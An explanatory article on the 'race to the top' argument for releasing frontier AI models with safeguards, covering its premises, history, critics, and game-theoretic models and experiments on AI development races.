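# The "race to the top" argument for releasing powerful AI models with safety guardrails

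## What the argument says

The "race to the top" is the argument that a company that considers advanced artificial intelligence dangerous should build it anyway. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has made this argument since 2023, mostly through its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On this view, a careful developer should build and sell models as powerful as its rivals', with safeguards, because its example and its success in the market will push the rest of the industry to be safer. Critics say that competing to release powerful models weakens safety, including at the company that set out to be careful.

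### Models, releases and guardrails

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Most are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic (2026) described the frontier models of September 2023 as "essentially chat interfaces". By early 2026, frontier models could browse the web, write and run code, and work through multi-step tasks on their own.

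Keeping up with this progress is expensive, and few companies can do it. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the number of chips going into a single model was growing two- to fivefold a year, while chips were also getting faster and algorithms more efficient. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic as ahead of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out, and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation above $1 trillion.

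Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. In a general release, any paying customer or the whole public gets access. A developer can also limit a model to selected partners or its own staff. Customers usually send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after which anyone can run and alter it.

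Guardrails, or safeguards, are measures that limit the harm a model does. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, restrict who gets access, and monitor use. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sorts such measures by stage: sealed-off test environments during research, close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) while only staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale once customers have it. OpenAI uses several layers so that harm would occur only if all of them failed.

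OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. This put Astra in the top category of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it applies when it finds them. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for the release. Supporters and critics of the race to the top disagree about whether this is a reasonable way to treat such a model.

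### The premises

Anthropic's statements since 2023 supply the parts of the argument. Assembled, they make five premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful companies take part.
2. A careful company influences the others most from the frontier.
3. Staying at the frontier takes revenue, and revenue takes releases.
4. Guardrails keep the harm from those releases low.
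5. Rivals, staff, customers and lawmakers then take up the careful company's practices.
6. So the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

The first premise appears almost word for word in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the document in which the company sets out how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic there calls its own existence a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers had better be at the frontier than leave it to others. Amodei gave the senators a geopolitical version, in which an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries. The two versions need different facts. One concerns what OpenAI or Google would do without Anthropic, the other what China would do without the United States, and a person could accept either and reject the other. (Neither settles whether "others would do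 it anyway" is a good moral reason for taking part.)

Anthropic has given two reasons for the second premise. The older one concerns research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to watch how those methods change as models grow. It adds that if large models are very dangerous, proving so will probably require large models. These points support having a frontier model but do not obviously support selling one, and Anthropic kept the first version of Claude for research for a while after training it in spring 2022. The other reason, influence over competitors, makes the race to the top a distinct argument.

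The third premise is that a developer must sell its powerful models as well as have them, though Anthropic discusses this less in its own texts than its readers do. A commenter in the online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* accepted that the money has to come from somewhere, so some releases and deals with large technology companies seem necessary, but observed that the result looked like an accelerated race. Revenue also serves a second purpose, since the stated aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is to show that a company can build carefully "and succeed commercially". A charity that built safe models at a loss would give a profit-seeking rival little reason to copy it. On this reasoning, even a developer with unlimited donations would have to compete for customers.

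The argument then depends heavily on the fourth premise. Anthropic's main example is the classifiers it built to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on for the relevant models in May 2025. The company reports that it did this alone and at reasonable cost, but concedes that safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. If that is right, the premise becomes weaker as models become more capable and safeguards matter more.

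### How practices are supposed to spread

Amodei gives his fullest account of the fifth premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, dates to November 30, 2026. He describes several channels of influence. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and favourable press, so competitors match the practices to avoid losing out. Detailed public analyses of risk also improve society's oversight, including oversight by lawmakers.

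Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, "X". When these candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works implicitly and in many places at once.

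This testimony comes from the person with the best view of one side of the transaction, who doesn't say what X is. The mechanism is still plausible, because a small number of researchers can choose among a small number of employers who badly want them. But candidates can more easily reward a practice they can see, such as a published policy or a research team, than an extra month of testing that no one outside the company hears about.

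Customers similarly overlook some harms, and have less reason to prevent them. A business that buys access to a model will pay for reliability, but the harm from an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack falls mostly on people outside the sale. There is some evidence that the public responds to a company's stance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But that was a reaction to a very public quarrel, and the surge in downloads doesn't show that any competitor changed its safety practices.

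Amodei also clarifies that "race to the top" means proving by example that a developer can act responsibly, and letting "market-like forces" lead other companies to follow. The phrase is commonly misread as hurrying to finish a safe AI before anyone else finishes an unsafe one. That goal would justify almost any speed, while setting an example works only if the company visibly behaves well. Amodei admits, though, that the example has more influence when the company is in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field.

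### From a safety rule to a reputation

The reasoning changed more over the years than the slogan did. The *Core views* essay of March 2023 based its argument on the need for research on large models. It acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since safety-motivated research might hasten the release of dangerous technology. It also warned that fast progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

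Amodei used the phrase in his July 2023 Senate testimony, calling the safety measures in Claude 2 a contribution to a "race to the top" on safety. He also gave three reasons for developing the technology despite his worries about it, but influence on competitors was not one of them. His reasons were that the benefits are enormous, that adversaries would otherwise take the lead, and that the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI.

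The argument became central in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's frontier safety framework. The policy's first version barred Anthropic from training or deploying models beyond certain danger levels until matching safeguards were ready. If every frontier developer adopted such a rule and were bound by it, a company would have to solve the safety problem posed by its next model before selling it, and the first to do so would reach the market first. In Anthropic's words, "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems".

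Anthropic spent the rest of that year promoting the idea. *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. *Red teaming and model evaluations* said Anthropic gave away data from red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its faults, "to stimulate a 'race to the top' dynamic". Other people had downloaded one dataset hundreds of thousands of times. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), delivered in Britain, extended the race to countries, which would build on each other's ideas as companies did. The remarks also presented scaling policies as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it, so Anthropic never claimed, at least officially, that competition would be enough.

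Later accounts of the argument rely on Anthropic setting an example for other companies. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that other companies followed with their own policies within months of Anthropic's, and that Anthropic had often, though not always, led the way. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* also links the race to the top to Anthropic competing in the market while voluntarily constraining itself. By November 2026, Amodei's essay attributed the pressure to job candidates, customers and journalists. This version doesn't depend on a binding rule, which suits Anthropic, since it had rewritten the RSP that February. But the pressure is less consistent, because reputation affects a company only when somebody notices what it does, while a rule that blocks a sale applies every time.

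### A different argument: iterative deployment

People often confuse the race to the top argument with OpenAI's own case for releasing powerful models, which is called iterative deployment. In a comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI described this as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" so that they benefit and society adjusts. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning systems generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still fairly low.

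OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* also argues that AI progress is continuous, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from real use of the current one. In this sense, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had once expected AI to become world-changing at a single moment, which would require outsized caution with each system. It says it applied that caution when it first held back GPT-2.

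Iterative deployment could work in a world with a single AI company, because its benefits would come from users finding faults and society getting used to the technology. The race to the top, by contrast, needs rivals who watch and imitate. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other. OpenAI could learn a lot from each release while every other company ignored its safety work, and Anthropic could inspire imitators with a model that it showed to very few people.

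Speed is the weak point of iterative deployment. Astral Codex Ten's post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* notes that an argument for gradual release does not support full-speed research. Adaptation requires both a series of steps and time between them. Robert Trager, a scholar of AI governance, told Fortune (2025) that the approach works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would stay that way. OpenAI acknowledged in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for instance if deployment were "accelerating an unsafe race", and said it would then change its plans significantly.

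### The case that release pressure erodes safety

Once several companies sell similar products, a company loses money every week it spends testing a finished model. It may lose customers to whoever releases first, and with them the revenue that pays for its next model. A careful company faces the same pressure as a careless one, perhaps more if safety work slows its models down. Under premise 3, it cannot decline to compete. It will therefore cut the most expensive tests, or keep its promises only as long as rivals make the same ones. Its own releases put the same pressure on those rivals, so the result is a race to the bottom even if no company has bad intentions.

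Matuschak argued in notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* that the founders, funders and employees of a company like Anthropic all face enormous incentives to accelerate. In Matuschak's view, a claim that they will not do so needs an extended justification, and *Core views* offered none. Nor did it explain why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's later account of recruitment replies to this second complaint. The complaint about incentives has become stronger as the sums involved have grown. A critic quoted by Axios in March 2026 said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic stands out only because it had talked most about safety.

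Others go further and argue that a reputation for safety makes the race worse. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) records that a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, aimed at Anthropic, on November 18, 2026, before the company's share sale. The signers, among them the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, accuse Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own successors) while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. If they are right, the channels Amodei describes also speed up the race. The researcher who joins because of practice X also helps make models more capable, and the investor reassured by X pays for more chips. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*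 (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic of "driving the race" while its executives publicly warn of extinction.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This seems right for faults that annoy a paying user. It is less reassuring about rare dangers that hurt someone else, which are the ones that worry both Anthropic and its critics. Amodei agrees with the critics that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and presents the race to the top as a counterweight, but it remains disputed which of the two is stronger.

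### An illustrative calculation

A small piece of arithmetic makes the dispute easier to see. The numbers are invented for illustration and nobody has measured them. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from AI would be 20% if the careful company did not exist. Its example then cuts the risk across the industry by a fifth, and its presence at the frontier, through faster competition and through whatever harm its own models do, raises the risk by a tenth:

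20% × 0.8 × 1.1 = 17.6%

The company has made the world safer by 2.4 percentage points. If its presence raises risk by 30% instead, the result is 20% × 0.8 × 1.3 = 20.8%, and the world would have been safer without it. The two effects cancel out when the rise is 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, an example that cuts risk by a fraction *e* can offset a rise of at most *e* / (1 − *e*).

| Example cuts risk by | Presence raises risk by | Risk with the company |
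|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 20.9% |

The break-even condition does not depend on the starting figure of 20%, so people who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is can still agree on whether Anthropic helps. The other two numbers do need to be estimated from evidence.

How much the company lowers risk depends partly on whether other developers imitate its safety practices. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. But a framework lowers risk only if the company keeps to it and the safeguards hold, so tests of guardrails and the history of rewritten policies are also relevant. How much the company adds to risk depends on how much it speeds up progress and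 hastens other releases. The evidence for this comes from measurements of the pace of progress and the histories of particular launches. Premise 1 also matters here, because the company's presence adds little risk if rivals would have built equally capable models just as soon. Formal models and experiments on competition are relevant to both estimates, since they concern how developers respond to one another.

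The two numbers also rise together. According to Amodei, a leader does more to raise rivals' safety standards and also accelerates the field more, while the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that is not in front. Suppose the company stayed a step behind, and so cut risk by 15% and raised it by only 2%. Total risk would be 20% × 0.85 × 1.02, or about 17.3%, slightly lower than the leader's 17.6%. The argument compares Anthropic with no Anthropic at all, so its conclusion could be true even if a slower Anthropic would have been safer still.

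## Formal models of competing AI companies

Whether a careful company lowers or raises the total risk depends largely on how its rivals react. Economists study such reactions with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most game-theoretic models of AI competition, the companies compete for a prize, usually the profit from being first, and a disaster at any one of them would hurt them all.

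### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each can be Careful or Fast. Customers spend 10 in total, split evenly if the companies make the same choice and 7 to 3 in favour of the Fast company if they don't. Being Careful costs 1 in extra testing. Each Fast company also causes accidents that cost it and its rival 1.5 each on average, for instance through a public backlash against AI. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell below gives the company's profit and then its rival's.

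| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is Careful | 4, 4 | 0.5, 5.5 |
| Company is Fast | 5.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

Against a Careful rival, Fast earns 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 and Careful earns 5 − 1 = 4. Against a Fast rival, Fast earns 5 − 3 = 2 and Careful earns 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. So Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both choose Fast and earn 2, although each would earn 4 if both chose Careful. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

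Fast is better by 1.5 in both columns. A company that switches to Fast gains 2 in sales and saves 1 on testing, but loses 1.5 to accidents. The switch does another 1.5 of damage to the rival, which the company has no reason to count.

Suppose some buyers prefer a careful supplier, so that sales of *m* move from the Fast company to the Careful one. Careful then earns 0.5 + *m* against a Fast rival, and Fast earns 5.5 − *m* against a Careful one. Once *m* exceeds 1.5, Careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. At that point the Fast company still sells more, 5.5 against 4.5. The race to the top can therefore work even if the careful company sells less than its rival, as long as it loses few enough sales that caution is more profitable.

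Making safety free does not change the outcome on its own. If the cost of testing falls from 1 to zero, Fast still earns 5.5 rather than 5, and 2 rather than 1.5, because it takes 2 in sales from its rival. Free testing does reduce the reward the careful company needs, since *m* now has to exceed only 0.5, but customers or someone else must still provide that reward.

Imitation could also help. Suppose a Fast rival would follow a careful company's example with probability *q* and otherwise stay Fast. Choosing Careful then earns 4*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, against 2 for Fast, so Careful is the better choice once *q* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. But the rival has no reason to follow within this game, because it earns 5.5 by staying Fast and 4 by copying. It would need another reason, such as gaining the recruits Amodei describes or believing that the careful company will give up if nobody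 joins it.

### The first models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, set the pattern for this literature. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its model and builds on it. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI avoids disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, the "enmity", measures how much the teams mind losing.

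When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by their enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. At 0.4, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to overtake, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 whenever the leader avoids disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If losing were worth nothing (*e* = 1), the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

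Part of this supports Anthropic's case, because a company well ahead of its rivals has room to be safe, though one only slightly ahead has almost none. In the model, no company is careful out of conviction, so any company with the same lead would make the same choice.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the idea to companies. If each company prefers first place to second and second to third, each has a reason to cut its spending on responsible development. They warned that this could continue until winning was barely worth the cost. But they pointed out that in ordinary industries, customers, liability law and regulation together raise the minimum level of product safety to one that most people accept.

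Later models mostly kept the race but left out the customers. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed alone, and no buyer pays extra for a safer product. An unsafe team works *s* times as fast as a safe one, so it takes *sb*/(*s* + 1) and leaves *b*/(*s* + 1) to the safe team, which also pays *c* for its precautions. With *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *s* = 7/3, the teams' shares and the cost of precautions match the sales and testing costs in the two-company game.

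### When danger slows the race

In the two-company game, a large enough danger would end the race. If each company that chose Fast lowered both companies' payoffs by more than 3 through accidents, instead of 1.5, Careful would be the better choice. The newer models differ on whether the danger from AI works this way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players in a race to AGI will race however large the catastrophe they risk, even when it would hit all of them. A small change to the two-company game shows part of the reason. Suppose one Fast company is enough to cause the whole disaster, which lowers each company's payoff by *D*, and a second Fast company adds no further harm. Against a Fast rival, a company gets 5 − *D* if it is Fast and 2 − *D* if it is Careful, so Fast is better by 3 however large *D* is. Against a Careful rival, Careful is better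 once *D* exceeds 3. The game then has two stable outcomes, both Fast or both Careful, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when each outcome can occur. Their two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a racing firm. Pacing means developing no faster than safety knowledge allows. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

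The results depend on what the two economists call the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from a position of safety. In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
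| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

At low hazard, firms earn more when both race than when both pace. At high hazard, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The middle range matters most for the race to the top, because both firms would earn more there by pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a rival that always races, a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. A leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less. Slowing down is more profitable if the rival would respond by slowing down too.

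A careful leader could do a lot of good in this middle range if its conduct persuaded rivals to expect pacing. The model doesn't describe how firms come to expect one outcome or the other, so it neither supports nor rules out that kind of influence.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety knowledge can rule out perpetual racing. Suppose the danger is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. If safety knowledge advances at *g* = 0.5, racing and pacing are both possible. If it advanced at 0.6 instead, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.8 and perpetual racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A company that published useful enough safety research might therefore end the race even if no rival admired its restraint. But the model doesn't include this possibility, because firms in it can't change the speed of safety progress.

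They also consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only on deployment. The longer the delay between development and deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes pacing impossible. This is a modest argument for releasing models promptly, because competitors can see from a released model how far its developer has got. But outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide the same information without a release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as an example.

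Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology up to a threshold and no further, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

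They then let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, two rational firms very probably stop when it is high, and either can happen in between. Getting news sooner about whether a rival has stopped can do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The two can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. They race to disaster if it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, and stopping becomes viable again only if it takes less than 0.6.

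Reputation therefore matters in this model, but in a different way than Amodei describes. A company known for keeping its promises even when doing so hurts its business makes it safer for its rival to stop. The rival would have to believe that the company will stop too, and that is harder to demonstrate than good testing or well-built classifiers.

### More companies, more haste

Anthropic's argument compares a world with the company to a world without it, so it matters how an extra competitor affects the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

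They also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is worse than the barely profitable race that Askell and colleagues had feared. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Anthropic's own premise that someone will build powerful AI regardless. Each firm can be right about that, given what the others are doing, even though the firms create the danger together.

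According to UChicago News, the same model also shows that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The competitors would slow down out of self-interest and would not need to admire the first firm or copy its methods. A promise that the company can rewrite when a rival pulls ahead would not be convincing.

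### Gan's estimates

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies these effects. In the model, three AI companies (labs) divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a catastrophe occurs at any lab, all three lose their stakes. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

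The common rule in the table sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
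| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model adds the comparison with the other arrangements. Gan leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its gains from having better AI sooner, so the common rule isn't the best policy for society.

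To explain the gap between 18 and 69 months, Gan asks how large a cut in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, delay costs the labs only the monthly discount rate *r*. A racing lab demands

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ is the advantage of a month's head start and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times what the labs would demand under a common rule.

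The two terms match the two forces in the two-company game. *Nr* is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term represents the contest, which is the gain from taking the prize from other labs. If speed stopped affecting the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on which force is removed first. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

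The result also depends on how dangerous takeoff is. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest would explain 69% of the gap when removed first and 44% on average, slightly less than the uncounted danger would. If the chance were below about 12%, three labs would not settle on the assumed research share, however strongly they competed. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates were not for an 18-month takeoff in particular, but the baseline numbers are still not a reliable guide for a reader who shares the typical researcher's view of the danger.

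### One lab's restraint

In Gan's baseline, if only one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

Even that overstates the lab's influence on its rivals. Gan's formula adds up the danger from the three labs with equal weights, so the risk would fall to about 61% if the rivals did not react. About 14 of the 18 percentage points therefore come from the restrained lab no longer adding danger of its own, and only about 4 from its effect on the others. Smaller sacrifices have smaller effects, so a lab that cuts its research to 10% brings its rivals down only to 46% and the total risk only to 68%.

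Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each surviving lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is relatively small. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown there has no effect on rivals. A voluntary pledge by all three labs to slow down would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again. On these numbers, a single company that slows down does some good, but it gives up most of its chance at the prize and hardly changes its rivals' behaviour.

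Anthropic, however, proposes to stay at the frontier and spread safety practices from there. Gan's more relevant calculation for this strategy assumes that every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Racing labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%.

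This is almost the same as the 53% for two labs with ordinary safety spending. On a literal reading, a third lab would roughly offset the danger it added if it inspired the whole industry to spend five times as much on safety. If its example only doubled safety spending, the risk would be 67.5%, and the world would have been safer with two labs. In the earlier break-even calculation, the third lab raises risk by about 42%, so its example has to cut risk by about 29% to compensate. The comparison is rough, because each lab Gan adds brings its own computing power, and the model does not estimate how much danger a real newcomer would add. It also assumes that the newcomer is no safer than the other labs.

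A careful company might publish better safety techniques, and two models differ on whether this would slow the race. In Gan's model, more productive safety research lowers risk, but labs respond by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result, in which faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In both models, such research makes a given race less dangerous. Neither offers evidence from actual companies that would settle whether it also slows the race.

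Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because every lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Turning the accord into law would make the controls binding but leave the incentive to speed up in place. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort or making it more productive, within the limits just described. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

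In Gan's model, only a binding rule or an ideal form of open source slows the labs to the coordinated pace. Under ideal open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

### The missing customers

The models leave out almost all of the rewards and copying that Amodei's account relies on. Gan leaves customers out of the payoffs and fixes safety effort, so no lab can compete on it. He fixes it because a lab that gained nothing from customers and could choose its own safety effort would move the customers' share of computing power into safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge grows by itself and profits depend only on capability.

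In the two-company game, this amounts to setting *m* to zero. The models then show what happens if nobody rewards care. Because they assume that nobody does, they can't be evidence for it. They give serious reason to doubt that a good example works by itself, but they can't refute an argument whose main mechanisms they leave out.

Adding realistic customers and employees to these models could strengthen the race to the bottom as well as the race to the top. The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race, so they face no pressure to release one AI model early to pay for the next. A reputation for safety also doesn't help any lab in these models raise money or hire researchers who would make it faster.

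*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does include buyers who care about safety. In its model, businesses pay a provider for access to its AI and bear costs when the AI behaves badly. They are willing to pay the provider for additional safety training, or to do the training themselves with their own data. Each business bargains with the provider over the access fee. The provider has a reason to invest in safety even though the paper assumes that it suffers no direct loss of reputation and has no legal liability for accidents. So *m* can be above zero for purely commercial reasons. But these businesses pay to reduce their own costs, so *m* may be much smaller for dangers to outsiders, such as an engineered pathogen, than for ordinary reliability problems.

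Imitation could partly make up for this. A company that invents a guardrail and publishes the method lowers the cost of care for everyone else. In the two-company game, lowering that cost reduces the shift in sales needed to make Careful the better choice. If published methods made safety free, a shift of 0.6 would be enough, although neither free safety nor a shift of 0.6 would be enough alone.

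## Experiments and surveys on competition and safety

In the formal models, companies choose the most profitable response to a rival, and in most of those models nobody rewards a company for being careful. Real people may behave differently in both respects. Two researchers have paid volunteers to take part in a simplified race. Surveys, app data and Anthropic's share offering give some evidence of what customers and investors reward.

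### People in a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play in pairs as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players who chose Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

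A player who won or tied could then suffer a "setback" that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. The rules imply an average race of nine rounds, and in a race of that length a player could expect to earn this many points:

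| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once takes the whole prize from a rival who never does, even at the highest risk. But when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn far less than two who always choose Safe. Groups at those two risk levels faced a dilemma much like the one in the two-company game.

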